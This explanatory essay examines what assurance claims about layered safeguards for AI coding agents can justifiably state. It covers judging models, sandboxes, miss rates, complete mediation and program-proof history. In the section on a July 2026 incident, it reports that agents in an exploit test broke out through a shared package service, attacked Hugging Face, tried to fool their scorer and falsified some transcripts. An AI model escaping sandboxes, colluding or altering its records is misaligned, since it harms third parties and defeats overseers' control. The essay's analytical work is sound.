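# What can justifiably be claimed about layered safeguards for AI agents

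## What a safeguard stack is and what a claim about it has to state

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Those actions can delete data, leak secrets or break a running service, so the organisations that build and deploy agents surround them with protections. These can include rules about what the agent may run, a confined space for it to work in, a second model that checks its proposed actions, and a person who approves the riskier ones. Each protection is called a layer, and all the layers around one agent, together with the connections between them, make up its safeguard stack.

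A company may also tell its customers or board that its safeguards are complete, verified or validated, or that the remaining risk is low. Such statements are assurance claims. An assurance claim attributes a named property to a named system under stated conditions, and other people rely on it. Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear plants have made these claims for decades, and they support them with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect a claim to its evidence. Builders of AI agents have begun to use the same words, and what they commit themselves to by doing so depends on how an agent works and what each layer can do.

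### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model returns a final message.

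The model only emits text. Whether that text results in a deleted file depends on the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. A safeguard can therefore intervene before text reaches the model, between a proposed action and its execution, during execution, or afterwards. A well-trained model is not enough because, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* points out, an attacker can still exploit it through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

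### Where the layers sit

Safety training happens before the loop starts. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and prefer cautious actions. This changes how often the model proposes something dangerous, but it does not stop a dangerous proposal after the model has made it. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* treats this layer as probabilistic, because training can make safe behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it.

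Classifiers are models that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspect. In a safeguard stack, they check what enters and leaves the agent's model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an input classifier that scans web pages, files and command output for hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent (prompt injection). When the classifier flags text, the text still reaches the model, but with a warning added to the prompt, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An output classifier checks what the model has produced, for example to filter harmful content before a user sees it.

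Fixed permission rules are lines of configuration that allow, block or hold a proposed action, according to its form, before it is executed. OpenAI (2026) gives examples from its own internal use: one rule lets Codex view proposed code changes without asking, and a network policy blocks some web domains, allows others and holds unfamiliar ones for approval. A rule applies the same way every time, so a careless one repeats its mistake. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", even though a Python script can do almost anything.

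A second model can judge the actions that the rules leave open. In Codex's Auto-review, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the proposed action's likely impact, then approves the action or denies it with a reason. Claude Code's judging model reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the judging model to approve an action it should deny.

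A sandbox limits what an action can reach while it runs. When Codex runs on a user's own machine, the operating system enforces these limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so they apply regardless of how anyone judges the command. A sandbox may not cover every tool, though. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox confines only the command-line tool that ships with Codex, and that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

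Monitoring mostly happens after an action has run. OpenAI's harness logs prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks. When an alert arrives, a triage agent reads the logs, and the security team reviews the agent's analysis. This can shorten an incident and inform the next set of rules.

Human review can happen at any of these points, most often just before execution. Microsoft recommends that program code, never the model, determine when review is required, because a model that could use its own reasoning to skip the review would defeat its purpose.

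The layers handle very different numbers of actions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the judging model. The model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. A figure for the judging model therefore describes about 7% of these actions.

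### Misses and false alarms

A layer that decides which actions to stop can make two kinds of error. It misses when it lets through an action it should stop, and it raises a false alarm when it stops an action it should let through. The miss rate is the share of misses among the actions the layer should stop, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false alarms among the actions it should let through. The rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other.

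Anthropic measured misses and false alarms for Claude Code's judging model, which runs a fast filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and it raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the filter and the check together missed 5.7%.

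The second, slower check made the miss rate worse because it receives only the actions that the filter has flagged. It can release those actions, but it cannot catch any that the filter passed. If Anthropic had connected the same two stages so that either could block an action, misses could only have fallen and false alarms could only have risen. The definition of a stack therefore has to include how the layers are connected as well as what they are.

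Human reviewers also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the judging model stopped 89% of the same commands.

### An example agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with four layers of safeguards. A rule layer blocks some commands, allows others and passes the rest to a single judging model. A human then reviews any action that the model approves but the rules mark as high-stakes, such as a change to a shared database. Actions that aren't blocked run in a sandbox, which confines them to the project's files and a short list of network addresses. The agent proposes thousands of actions each month, and the stack should stop 100 of them. In practice nobody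 would know this number exactly, but fixing it makes the claims easy to compare, because a 5% miss rate for the whole stack then means that five harmful actions get through each month.

### The parts of a usable claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of an unambiguously defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. A claim about an agent's safeguards therefore has to state six things: the property, the exact system and version, the operating conditions, the adversary, the period and the confidence. The standard's definition does not list the adversary separately, and it could be counted among the conditions, but attackers matter so much to these systems that a claim should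 state it separately.

The example company might write:

> From 1 January to 31 March, we will run release 4.2 of our coding agent with rule file 17 and the December version of the judging model, in our private repositories and without production passwords. This setup will let through at most 5 of every 100 proposed actions that would delete or disclose company data. We assume the attacker can plant text in web pages but does not know our rules. We hold this claim with 95% confidence.

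That is a clumsy paragraph and no marketing department would print it. Each part is there because the rest means something else without it.

Without the words "that would delete or disclose company data", the property covers stopping bad actions in general. A customer will reasonably suppose that this includes switching off a security log, which the company never tested. The choice of property can also change the measured rate considerably. Codex's judging model stopped 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases when Trębacz and colleagues counted three kinds of attack, and 90.2% when they added destructive deletion and data tampering. They attributed most of the additional misses to cases that were not serious enough to block, often in agreement with the researchers' own judgement. The property therefore has to include a definition of the actions that the stack "ought to stop".

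The claim has to give the release number and the versions, because otherwise it refers to whatever the company is running when someone reads it. Anthropic named the exact builds in its comparison of Claude Code with Codex, and added that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, count such record-keeping among the minimum requirements for trusting any system, since otherwise nobody knows which system the evidence concerns. The claim also has to state what the system includes. Anthropic's comparison used a browser connection built by the testers and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser product, so its figures do not describe the full stack that a customer would have.

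Operating conditions can matter more than any other part of a claim. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, gave Claude Code's auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, a miss rate of 81.0%, against Anthropic's 17%. The two figures are compatible, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous and the count included file edits that never go to the judging model. But a reader who sees only "17%" cannot tell which situation it describes. Aviation regulators attach more weight to context than most. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the US authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only in its role within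 a specific aircraft, because the hazards all lie in the software's surroundings.

If the company leaves out its sentence about the attacker, the claim seems to cover every attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, someone has hijacked it with planted text, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The first two involve no adversary. The third involves an outsider, who may be adaptive, meaning that they change tactics in response to the safeguards. In the fourth, the agent itself is the adversary. A result for one of these cases carries over poorly to the others. Trębacz and colleagues warn that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions. After a round of attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and a round of repairs, Claude Code's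 judging model missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks. Anthropic likewise cautions against reading that as the miss rate on ordinary traffic, which is far less malicious.

A claim about a safeguard stack has to state the dates it covers, because a reader who finds none will tend to assume that it still holds. The definition in the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *claim* entry allows a claim to describe either a single moment or a stretch of time. A stack's performance can change even when nobody edits the stack. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a stack that relies on a human reviewer can have a different miss rate in the afternoon than in the morning. Systems and their surroundings also change after delivery, so ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) calls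 for updating assurance cases as they do.

Finally, the claim has to state a confidence level. Bloomfield and Rushby separate two judgements an assurance case has to make: how safe the system is, and how sure anyone can be of that assessment. In the company's claim, "at most 5 of every 100" is the first judgement and "95% confidence" is the second, which they would read as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. The two are easy to confuse here because a stack that misses 5% also stops 95%. Without the claim's last sentence, which gives the confidence, the limit would still be 5 in 100, but nobody could tell whether it came from forty trials, four thousand, or a guess.

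Vagueness also makes a claim harder to refute. If the company had claimed only that its agent stops dangerous actions, it could dismiss any reported failure by saying that the version was old, the setting unusual or the attacker exceptionally skilled. The full claim rules out those replies in advance, which is much of its value to the people who rely on it.

### Seven claims about the example agent

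The owner of the example agent is unlikely to start with anything so long. These are the sentences one would expect to find in a sales document or a report to the board:

1. The stack is complete.
2. The policy engine is formally verified. (The policy engine is the program that applies the rule layer. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the written requirement against which engineers check it.)
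3. The safeguards have been validated. (Validation asks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need in its real setting.)
4. There was no miss in 600 tests.
5. Two layers that each stop 90% together stop 99%. (Of the 100 harmful proposals a month, one would get past both layers instead of ten getting past either one alone.)
6. The agent is safe to deploy.
7. The residual risk is low. (Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.)

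## Four meanings of "complete"

When the owner of the example agent tells the board that the safeguard stack is complete, the sentence could mean any of four things:

- Every action with an outside effect passes through a check (complete mediation).
- At least one layer addresses each threat on a published list (list coverage).
- The company has identified every way the agent could cause harm (complete hazard identification).
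- Evidence supports every step of the company's safety argument, and the company has answered every known objection to it (a complete argument).

A board member who hears "complete" will probably conclude that the company has identified every hazard. Complete hazard identification is the only one of the four meanings that no company can show it has achieved.

### Complete mediation

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out a specialist panel's answer, which centred on the reference monitor. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that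 does this:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If users could tamper with the mechanism, its decisions would be worthless. If the system suspended it for some programs, those programs would become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. If the mechanism were too large to analyse, nobody could know whether it worked correctly or always ran.

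Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system did a job on the program's behalf, such as reading from a device. Even if the operating system did the checking during those jobs, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

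In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Coding agents often rely on remembered results. The OpenAI staff who allowed every "python" command made one early decision that replaced a separate decision on each later command.

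An agent's effects need checking, and its commands are only a rough guide to them. In the example company, the rule layer checks the command that starts a script but not the hundred file changes the script then makes, which only the sandbox can limit. This doesn't mean one layer has to check everything. In Codex, for example, the sandbox confines most actions, and these never reach the judging model.

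A company can show complete mediation for a boundary it names. It first lists every route by which the agent, or a program the agent starts, can affect something beyond the boundary. These routes include network requests, connected tools and any service that several agents share. For each route, engineers show from the code and configuration that a check runs first, and then test the route to confirm it. They also have to look for routes missing from the list, which is manageable for a sandbox with two exits and much harder for a laptop with forty connected tools. Formal proofs about a policy engine usually assume that all effects pass through one interface, so someone has to check that assumption separately.

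Even with complete mediation, the check can decide wrongly. If all 100 harmful proposals in a month reach a judging model with a 10% miss rate, mediation is complete and ten still get past the model. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* makes the related point that an autonomous system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, for example because its permissions were too broad.

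### Coverage of a published list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community led by a nonprofit foundation, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. They include goal hijacking (in which an attacker redirects the agent), tool misuse, memory poisoning, and rogue agents that act outside their defined scope.

Four months later Microsoft released a set of open-source safeguards for agents. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) calls them the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". The project's compliance page, *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, marks each risk "Covered" and names the component responsible.

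That establishes that Microsoft has matched at least one component to each risk, but not how many attacks the component stops, because the page gives no miss rates. For example, Microsoft defines goal hijacking on the compliance page as manipulating an agent's objectives through indirect prompt injection or poisoned inputs. It illustrates the protection with a read-only agent that tries to delete a production database and fails. Yet according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or a series of individually permitted actions that adds up to a malicious one. Few readers would guess from the word "Covered" that the toolkit blocks forbidden actions a hijacked agent might try but doesn't detect that kind of hijacking.

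The same project has a different assessment in Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, which uses a version of the list with eleven risks. Microsoft there rates eight risks as fully covered and three as partly covered. On those three, the two pages are hard to reconcile:

| Risk | Page with ten risks | Page with eleven risks |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised plugins, tools or software dependencies | Covered, by an inventory of models, data and software packages | Partial: no software inventory and no scan for vulnerable dependencies |
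| Poisoned memory | Covered, by access rules for memory and cross-checks between models | Partial: no dedicated module to isolate memory or check its integrity |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Covered, by human approval workflows | Partial: no built-in human approval workflows |

The pages may describe different versions or parts of the toolkit, but a customer who asked whether it covers the OWASP risks could get either answer. Microsoft labels the eleven-risk page an internal self-assessment, not a certification or outside audit, and warns users not to treat any of the toolkit's built-in rule sets as exhaustive.

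So a company can show list coverage if it names the edition of the list and states what it counts as covering a risk. This is modest but useful, because comparing a stack with somebody else's list is an easy way to notice that a whole layer is missing.

### Complete hazard identification

A company that searches for hazards can list the ones it finds. To show that the list is complete, it would have to show that it missed none, and it has no master list to compare with.

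Trying to list everything the agent could do doesn't solve the problem. If the example agent has 20 tools, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five tool calls, and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. These counts leave out the different inputs the agent could give each tool, and sequences can run to hundreds of calls. Even if a computer could try them all, the main difficulty would remain, because a list contains only what people thought to describe. If the engineers' diagram shows a server as a source of software packages, their list of hazards will probably include malicious packages but not agents leaving messages for each other on that server, because nothing in the diagram suggests it.

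Saltzer and Schroeder saw the difficulty in 1975. The aim of security is negative, to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving success means showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Anderson had made a similar point about "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system in order to test it. Their results depended heavily on who was in the team, and fixing the flaws they found gave no assurance that they had found them all. If a team failed to break in, Anderson thought that the only justified conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. (At the time he knew of no team that had failed.)

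"Unknown" seems a little too severe. When a skilled team with plenty of time finds nothing, that is some evidence, and two teams can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose each team finds 20 hazards and ten appear on both lists. Each team has then found half of what the other found, which suggests about 40 hazards in all. Together the teams have found 30, so about ten remain. But this assumes that the teams searched independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that neither team would recognise. The company can therefore report how it searched, for how long and what it found, but it cannot claim to have found everything.

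### A complete argument

An assurance case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The example company might argue that its agent will not disclose company data because data cannot leave through the network, connected tools or the text the agent shows users. This argument is complete if evidence supports all three smaller claims, the three together establish the large one, and the company has dealt with every known defeater. A defeater is a specific reason for thinking that part of the argument is wrong.

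A reviewer can check all this by working through the document, so a company can show that its argument is complete on a given date. But this kind of completeness covers only "known" defeaters, and a company that never asks anyone for objections will have none to answer. The claim should therefore state who looked for defeaters and when they stopped.

The company can infer the large claim from the smaller ones only if the network, the connected tools and the displayed text are the only ways for data to leave. If the company can list every exit from a named boundary, complete mediation supports that inference. Otherwise the inference depends on the company having thought of every exit, and readers of a tidy argument can miss that nobody has shown this.

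### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in most training and testing, agents are "meant to remain isolated from one another". They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package service that it hosted internally and that had internet access. The agents used this service to exchange messages. They also exploited vulnerabilities in it to reach the internet, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

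The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service. |
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet through the service. At about the same time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access. |
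| 27 June | After a security alert, responders find ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the service unavailable. Responders discover that agents have gained administrator access to it, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making fixes. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again. |
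| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On OpenAI's side, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents' main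 reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eleven days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first ran code at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

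The agents also altered some records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command, but the transcript showed a different word from the one the command should have printed. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By contrast, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a company that relies on logs to show that every action passed a check has to prevent the agent from altering them, so Anderson's rule against tampering should apply to the logs as well as to the check.

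OpenAI writes that it "had tested and validated this sandbox". The sandbox was supposed to provide isolation, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete when no information or control can flow between compartments. So the assurance claim that failed was complete mediation, meaning that nothing would pass between agents, or between an agent and the internet, except as OpenAI's rules allowed. On 9 July the controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then got out through the package service.

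Reaching the internet that way required a vulnerability, which OpenAI could patch once it knew about it. The agents didn't need a vulnerability to exchange messages in May, because they used the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software. The design itself contained an unchecked route between agents, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that any mechanism shared between users is a potential path for information.

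List coverage would not have prevented the incident either. OpenAI names several risks that the sandbox's network controls were supposed to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility into a model's network activity. Uncontrolled outbound traffic happened anyway, and the list does not include messages between agents.

A company can evidently identify a hazard and still leave it out of the relevant decision. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorised attack, but this hazard was foreseeable, because people at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident in early July.

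Wijk and colleagues could check how complete their own evidence was because they had a record of the board's messages to sample from. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI could not run a similar check for ExploitGym because nobody there had a list of everything that could go wrong with it.

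Suppose OpenAI had written out its argument for the sandbox on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. One step would have been that agents can use the package service only to install software. The events of May and June were already known defeaters of that step. The fixes of 5 and 6 July removed the shared credentials from new tests, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and limited the requests agents could make. They addressed particular weaknesses, but not the general objection that a shared service with internet access can carry messages and traffic. The argument would therefore have been incomplete given what OpenAI already knew that day, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

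### Is completeness an impossible standard?

An engineer might object that no real system is complete, so demanding completeness only rewards companies willing to exaggerate. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and adds that gaps keep appearing as people make mistakes or combine changes that looked unrelated. On this view, companies should stop using the word "complete" and talk about how much overlapping controls reduce the risk.

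The objection is right about hazard identification but much weaker against complete mediation and list coverage, because each becomes a limited question once the claim names a boundary or a list. For example, either every network request from a particular sandbox passes through a particular filter or some do not. In OpenAI's sandbox in May, with the package service included, some requests bypassed the filter, and knowing that would have been very useful.

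The engineer could rightly object that a company will draw the boundary to suit itself, for example by leaving out the package service so that the sandbox looks complete. But a customer who reads the boundary can see what the company left out and ask about it, which is impossible when the claim is just "complete".

A more serious difficulty is that the boundary itself can fail. On 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. Engineers can list the routes in a design and test the check on each one, but an undiscovered flaw can add a route that nobody designed. Anderson asked for a small mechanism for this reason, and a large sandbox built from other companies' software will never fully meet his requirement. The claim can still be worth making if the people making it say when they verified it and promise to verify it again after each change.

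The owner of the example agent could then replace "the stack is complete" with this:

> In release 4.2 of our coding agent, with rule file 17, we know of no route by which the agent or a program it starts can affect anything outside the project folder without first passing through the rule layer or the sandbox's network filter. We count the package server and all connected tools as outside. We tested every route on our published list on 1 January and will test them again after each change. At least one active layer addresses each of the ten risks in OWASP's December 2025 list for agentic applications, and we publish the layer and its measured miss rate for each. We have answered, or listed as open, every objection our outside reviewers raised before 1 January. We do not claim to have identified every hazard.

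## What the disputes over program proofs settled

Anyone who calls the example agent's policy engine formally verified is claiming that a mathematical proof shows the program meets its specification. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much confidence such a proof deserves. The argument twice filled the letters pages of their professional magazine, and a related dispute over a microprocessor reached the High Court in Britain. Since then, engineers have completed proofs for several substantial programs, and other people have tried to break those programs.

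### How a program proof works

One letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, November 1979) gives a small example. W. D. Maurer, who taught program verification, had a colleague who could not work out why a certain sorting program ever stops. The program sorts a list of 100 numbers, starting at position 1. At each position, it compares the number there with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward one position. If not, it swaps them and moves back one position, or forward if it is already at the start. It stops when it reaches position 100. Because it can move back as well as forward, it might conceivably run forever.

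Maurer found the answer while driving home and turned back to tell his colleague. Let I be the current position and U the number of pairs, anywhere in the list, that are in the wrong order. The quantity to watch is 2U − I + 99. It is never negative at a comparison, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99. Each comparison then has one of three outcomes:

- Without a swap, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
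- With a swap and a step back, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap at the start of the list, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

The quantity is a whole number that keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so the program must eventually stop. It starts at 9,998 or less, so the program makes fewer than 10,000 comparisons. This holds for every possible list. Nobody could establish that by testing every ordering, because a hundred different numbers can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

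A full proof of correctness also needs an entry assertion, which states what must be true when the program starts, and an exit assertion, which states what will be true when it stops. The specification here has to require that no number is larger than the one after it and that the list still contains the numbers it started with. If the exit assertion stated only the first, more obvious requirement, a program that overwrote the whole list with zeros would satisfy it, and its proof would be valid.

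### The argument of 1979

Maurer was replying to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) had predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which other people read its proof, restate it, generalise it and use it.
2. Proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to read, so they never go through this process.
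3. The specifications of real programs are long and complicated, and they keep changing.
4. A proof about one version of a program does not carry over to the next.
5. Proofs about programs therefore cannot give anyone much confidence in real software.

De Millo and colleagues supported their claim about mathematics with historical examples. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group produced another proof that agreed with the American result. De Millo and colleagues concluded that a proof by itself does little to make a theorem believable.

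They thought nobody would do the same work for a program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". He then knows that the program is provably correct, but not how reliable it is or what it will do outside its limits.

Their objections to specifications don't depend on anyone's boredom. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system filled volumes that no one believed to be complete. People's requirements for a program also start out informal, so somebody has to turn them into formal statements, and no formal proof can cover that step. They added that a proof is valuable only if the program and the specification were derived independently. In practice, when the two disagree, engineers change one in light of the other.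 The example company could do this without bad intent. If the proof of its policy engine fails on an awkward rule, the quickest fix may be to weaken the rule.

### A computer as the reader

Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that nobody should decide the matter "by a general election". He compared a program that had only passed some tests to a conjecture. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had mainly wanted the magazine to change its rules for publishing algorithms, which specified programming dialects, indentation and comments but did not require any argument that the algorithm worked. He also thought De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but had then framed the debate as one between sensible engineers who ignored verification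 and its most naive advocates.

Maurer's letter contained the reply that has lasted. He pointed out that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce. People could come to trust a program that checks proofs in the same way, and then it wouldn't matter that the proofs are boring.

Maurer also denied that every change to a program means starting its proof again. A program made of a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. When a programmer changes one subroutine, the others still satisfy their own entry and exit assertions, so most of the earlier proofs still hold. He offered to prove the correctness of a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

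De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had enjoyed thinking about his sorting program because it was short and interesting, and asked whether he would feel the same about a report writer in an accounting package. They also said there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that proofs worked as well as ordinary testing. The first objection no longer applies once a computer checks the proofs. The second was fair in 1979 and was not answered for about thirty years.

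Another correspondent, Harvey Abramson, asked advocates of machine checking who verifies the verifier. A small, separate program can partly solve this problem by checking finished proofs, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, the computer scientist Avra Cohn credits K. Hanna with the idea of a standard proof format, which would let one laboratory check another's proofs with its own software. This reduces how much software people have to trust, though never to zero.

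*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reassessed the dispute after computers had checked proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Jordan curve theorem and the theorem on the distribution of prime numbers. These formal proofs ran to between 30,000 and 75,000 lines. The paper's most telling example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After three years, the reviewers for a leading journal believed the proof but could not check all of it. Because the social process had reached its limit, Hales set out to have a computer check the proof, and he eventually succeeded.

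Asperti and colleagues think a proof serves two purposes, to certify that a statement is true and to explain why, and that computers can take over the first while people keep the second. They don't think formal checking competes with the social process, since people still have to choose the definitions and find the ideas.

Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, defended the original paper by arguing that a good proof explains something and leads to new results. That is true of mathematics, but a customer of the example company does not need the proof of a policy engine to be illuminating. Lipton also asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?", and that question matters more to the customer.

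Maurer had already conceded this point in 1979. He wrote that a proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is correct, because "we have no way of proving what users want". In his experience, errors in the specification usually outnumbered errors in the program. He expected verified programs to go wrong as employees do when they work to rule, for example by posting a cheque for $0.00 because their specifications did not forbid it.

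Richard Hill, a software developer who wrote in support of De Millo and colleagues, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. They spent 48% of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Only 17% of that time went to emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40% went to enhancements for users. These figures describe business software of the 1970s, and a bug in a safeguard may do far more harm than the time needed to fix it would indicate. Still, they suggest that a lot of trouble can remain even when a program does exactly what its specification requires.

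### Fetzer and the physical machine

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that the idea of proving programs correct rests on an ambiguity. Logic can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can establish what it will do. He concluded that it was "not even a theoretical possibility" for proof to be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

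The proof of Maurer's sorting program assumes that a number stays in memory until the program moves it. If a memory chip fails and changes a number halfway through, the list may come out unsorted even though the proof contains no mistake.

Ten researchers responded to Fetzer's article with a letter, printed in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification* in March 1989, that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They had three substantial complaints. They said Fetzer had attributed to their field a goal that no one in it had published, an absolute guarantee about execution on real hardware. He had also overlooked proofs about compilers, operating systems and hardware, which take the reasoning well below the level of an abstract program. Finally, they said his argument, if it worked, would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

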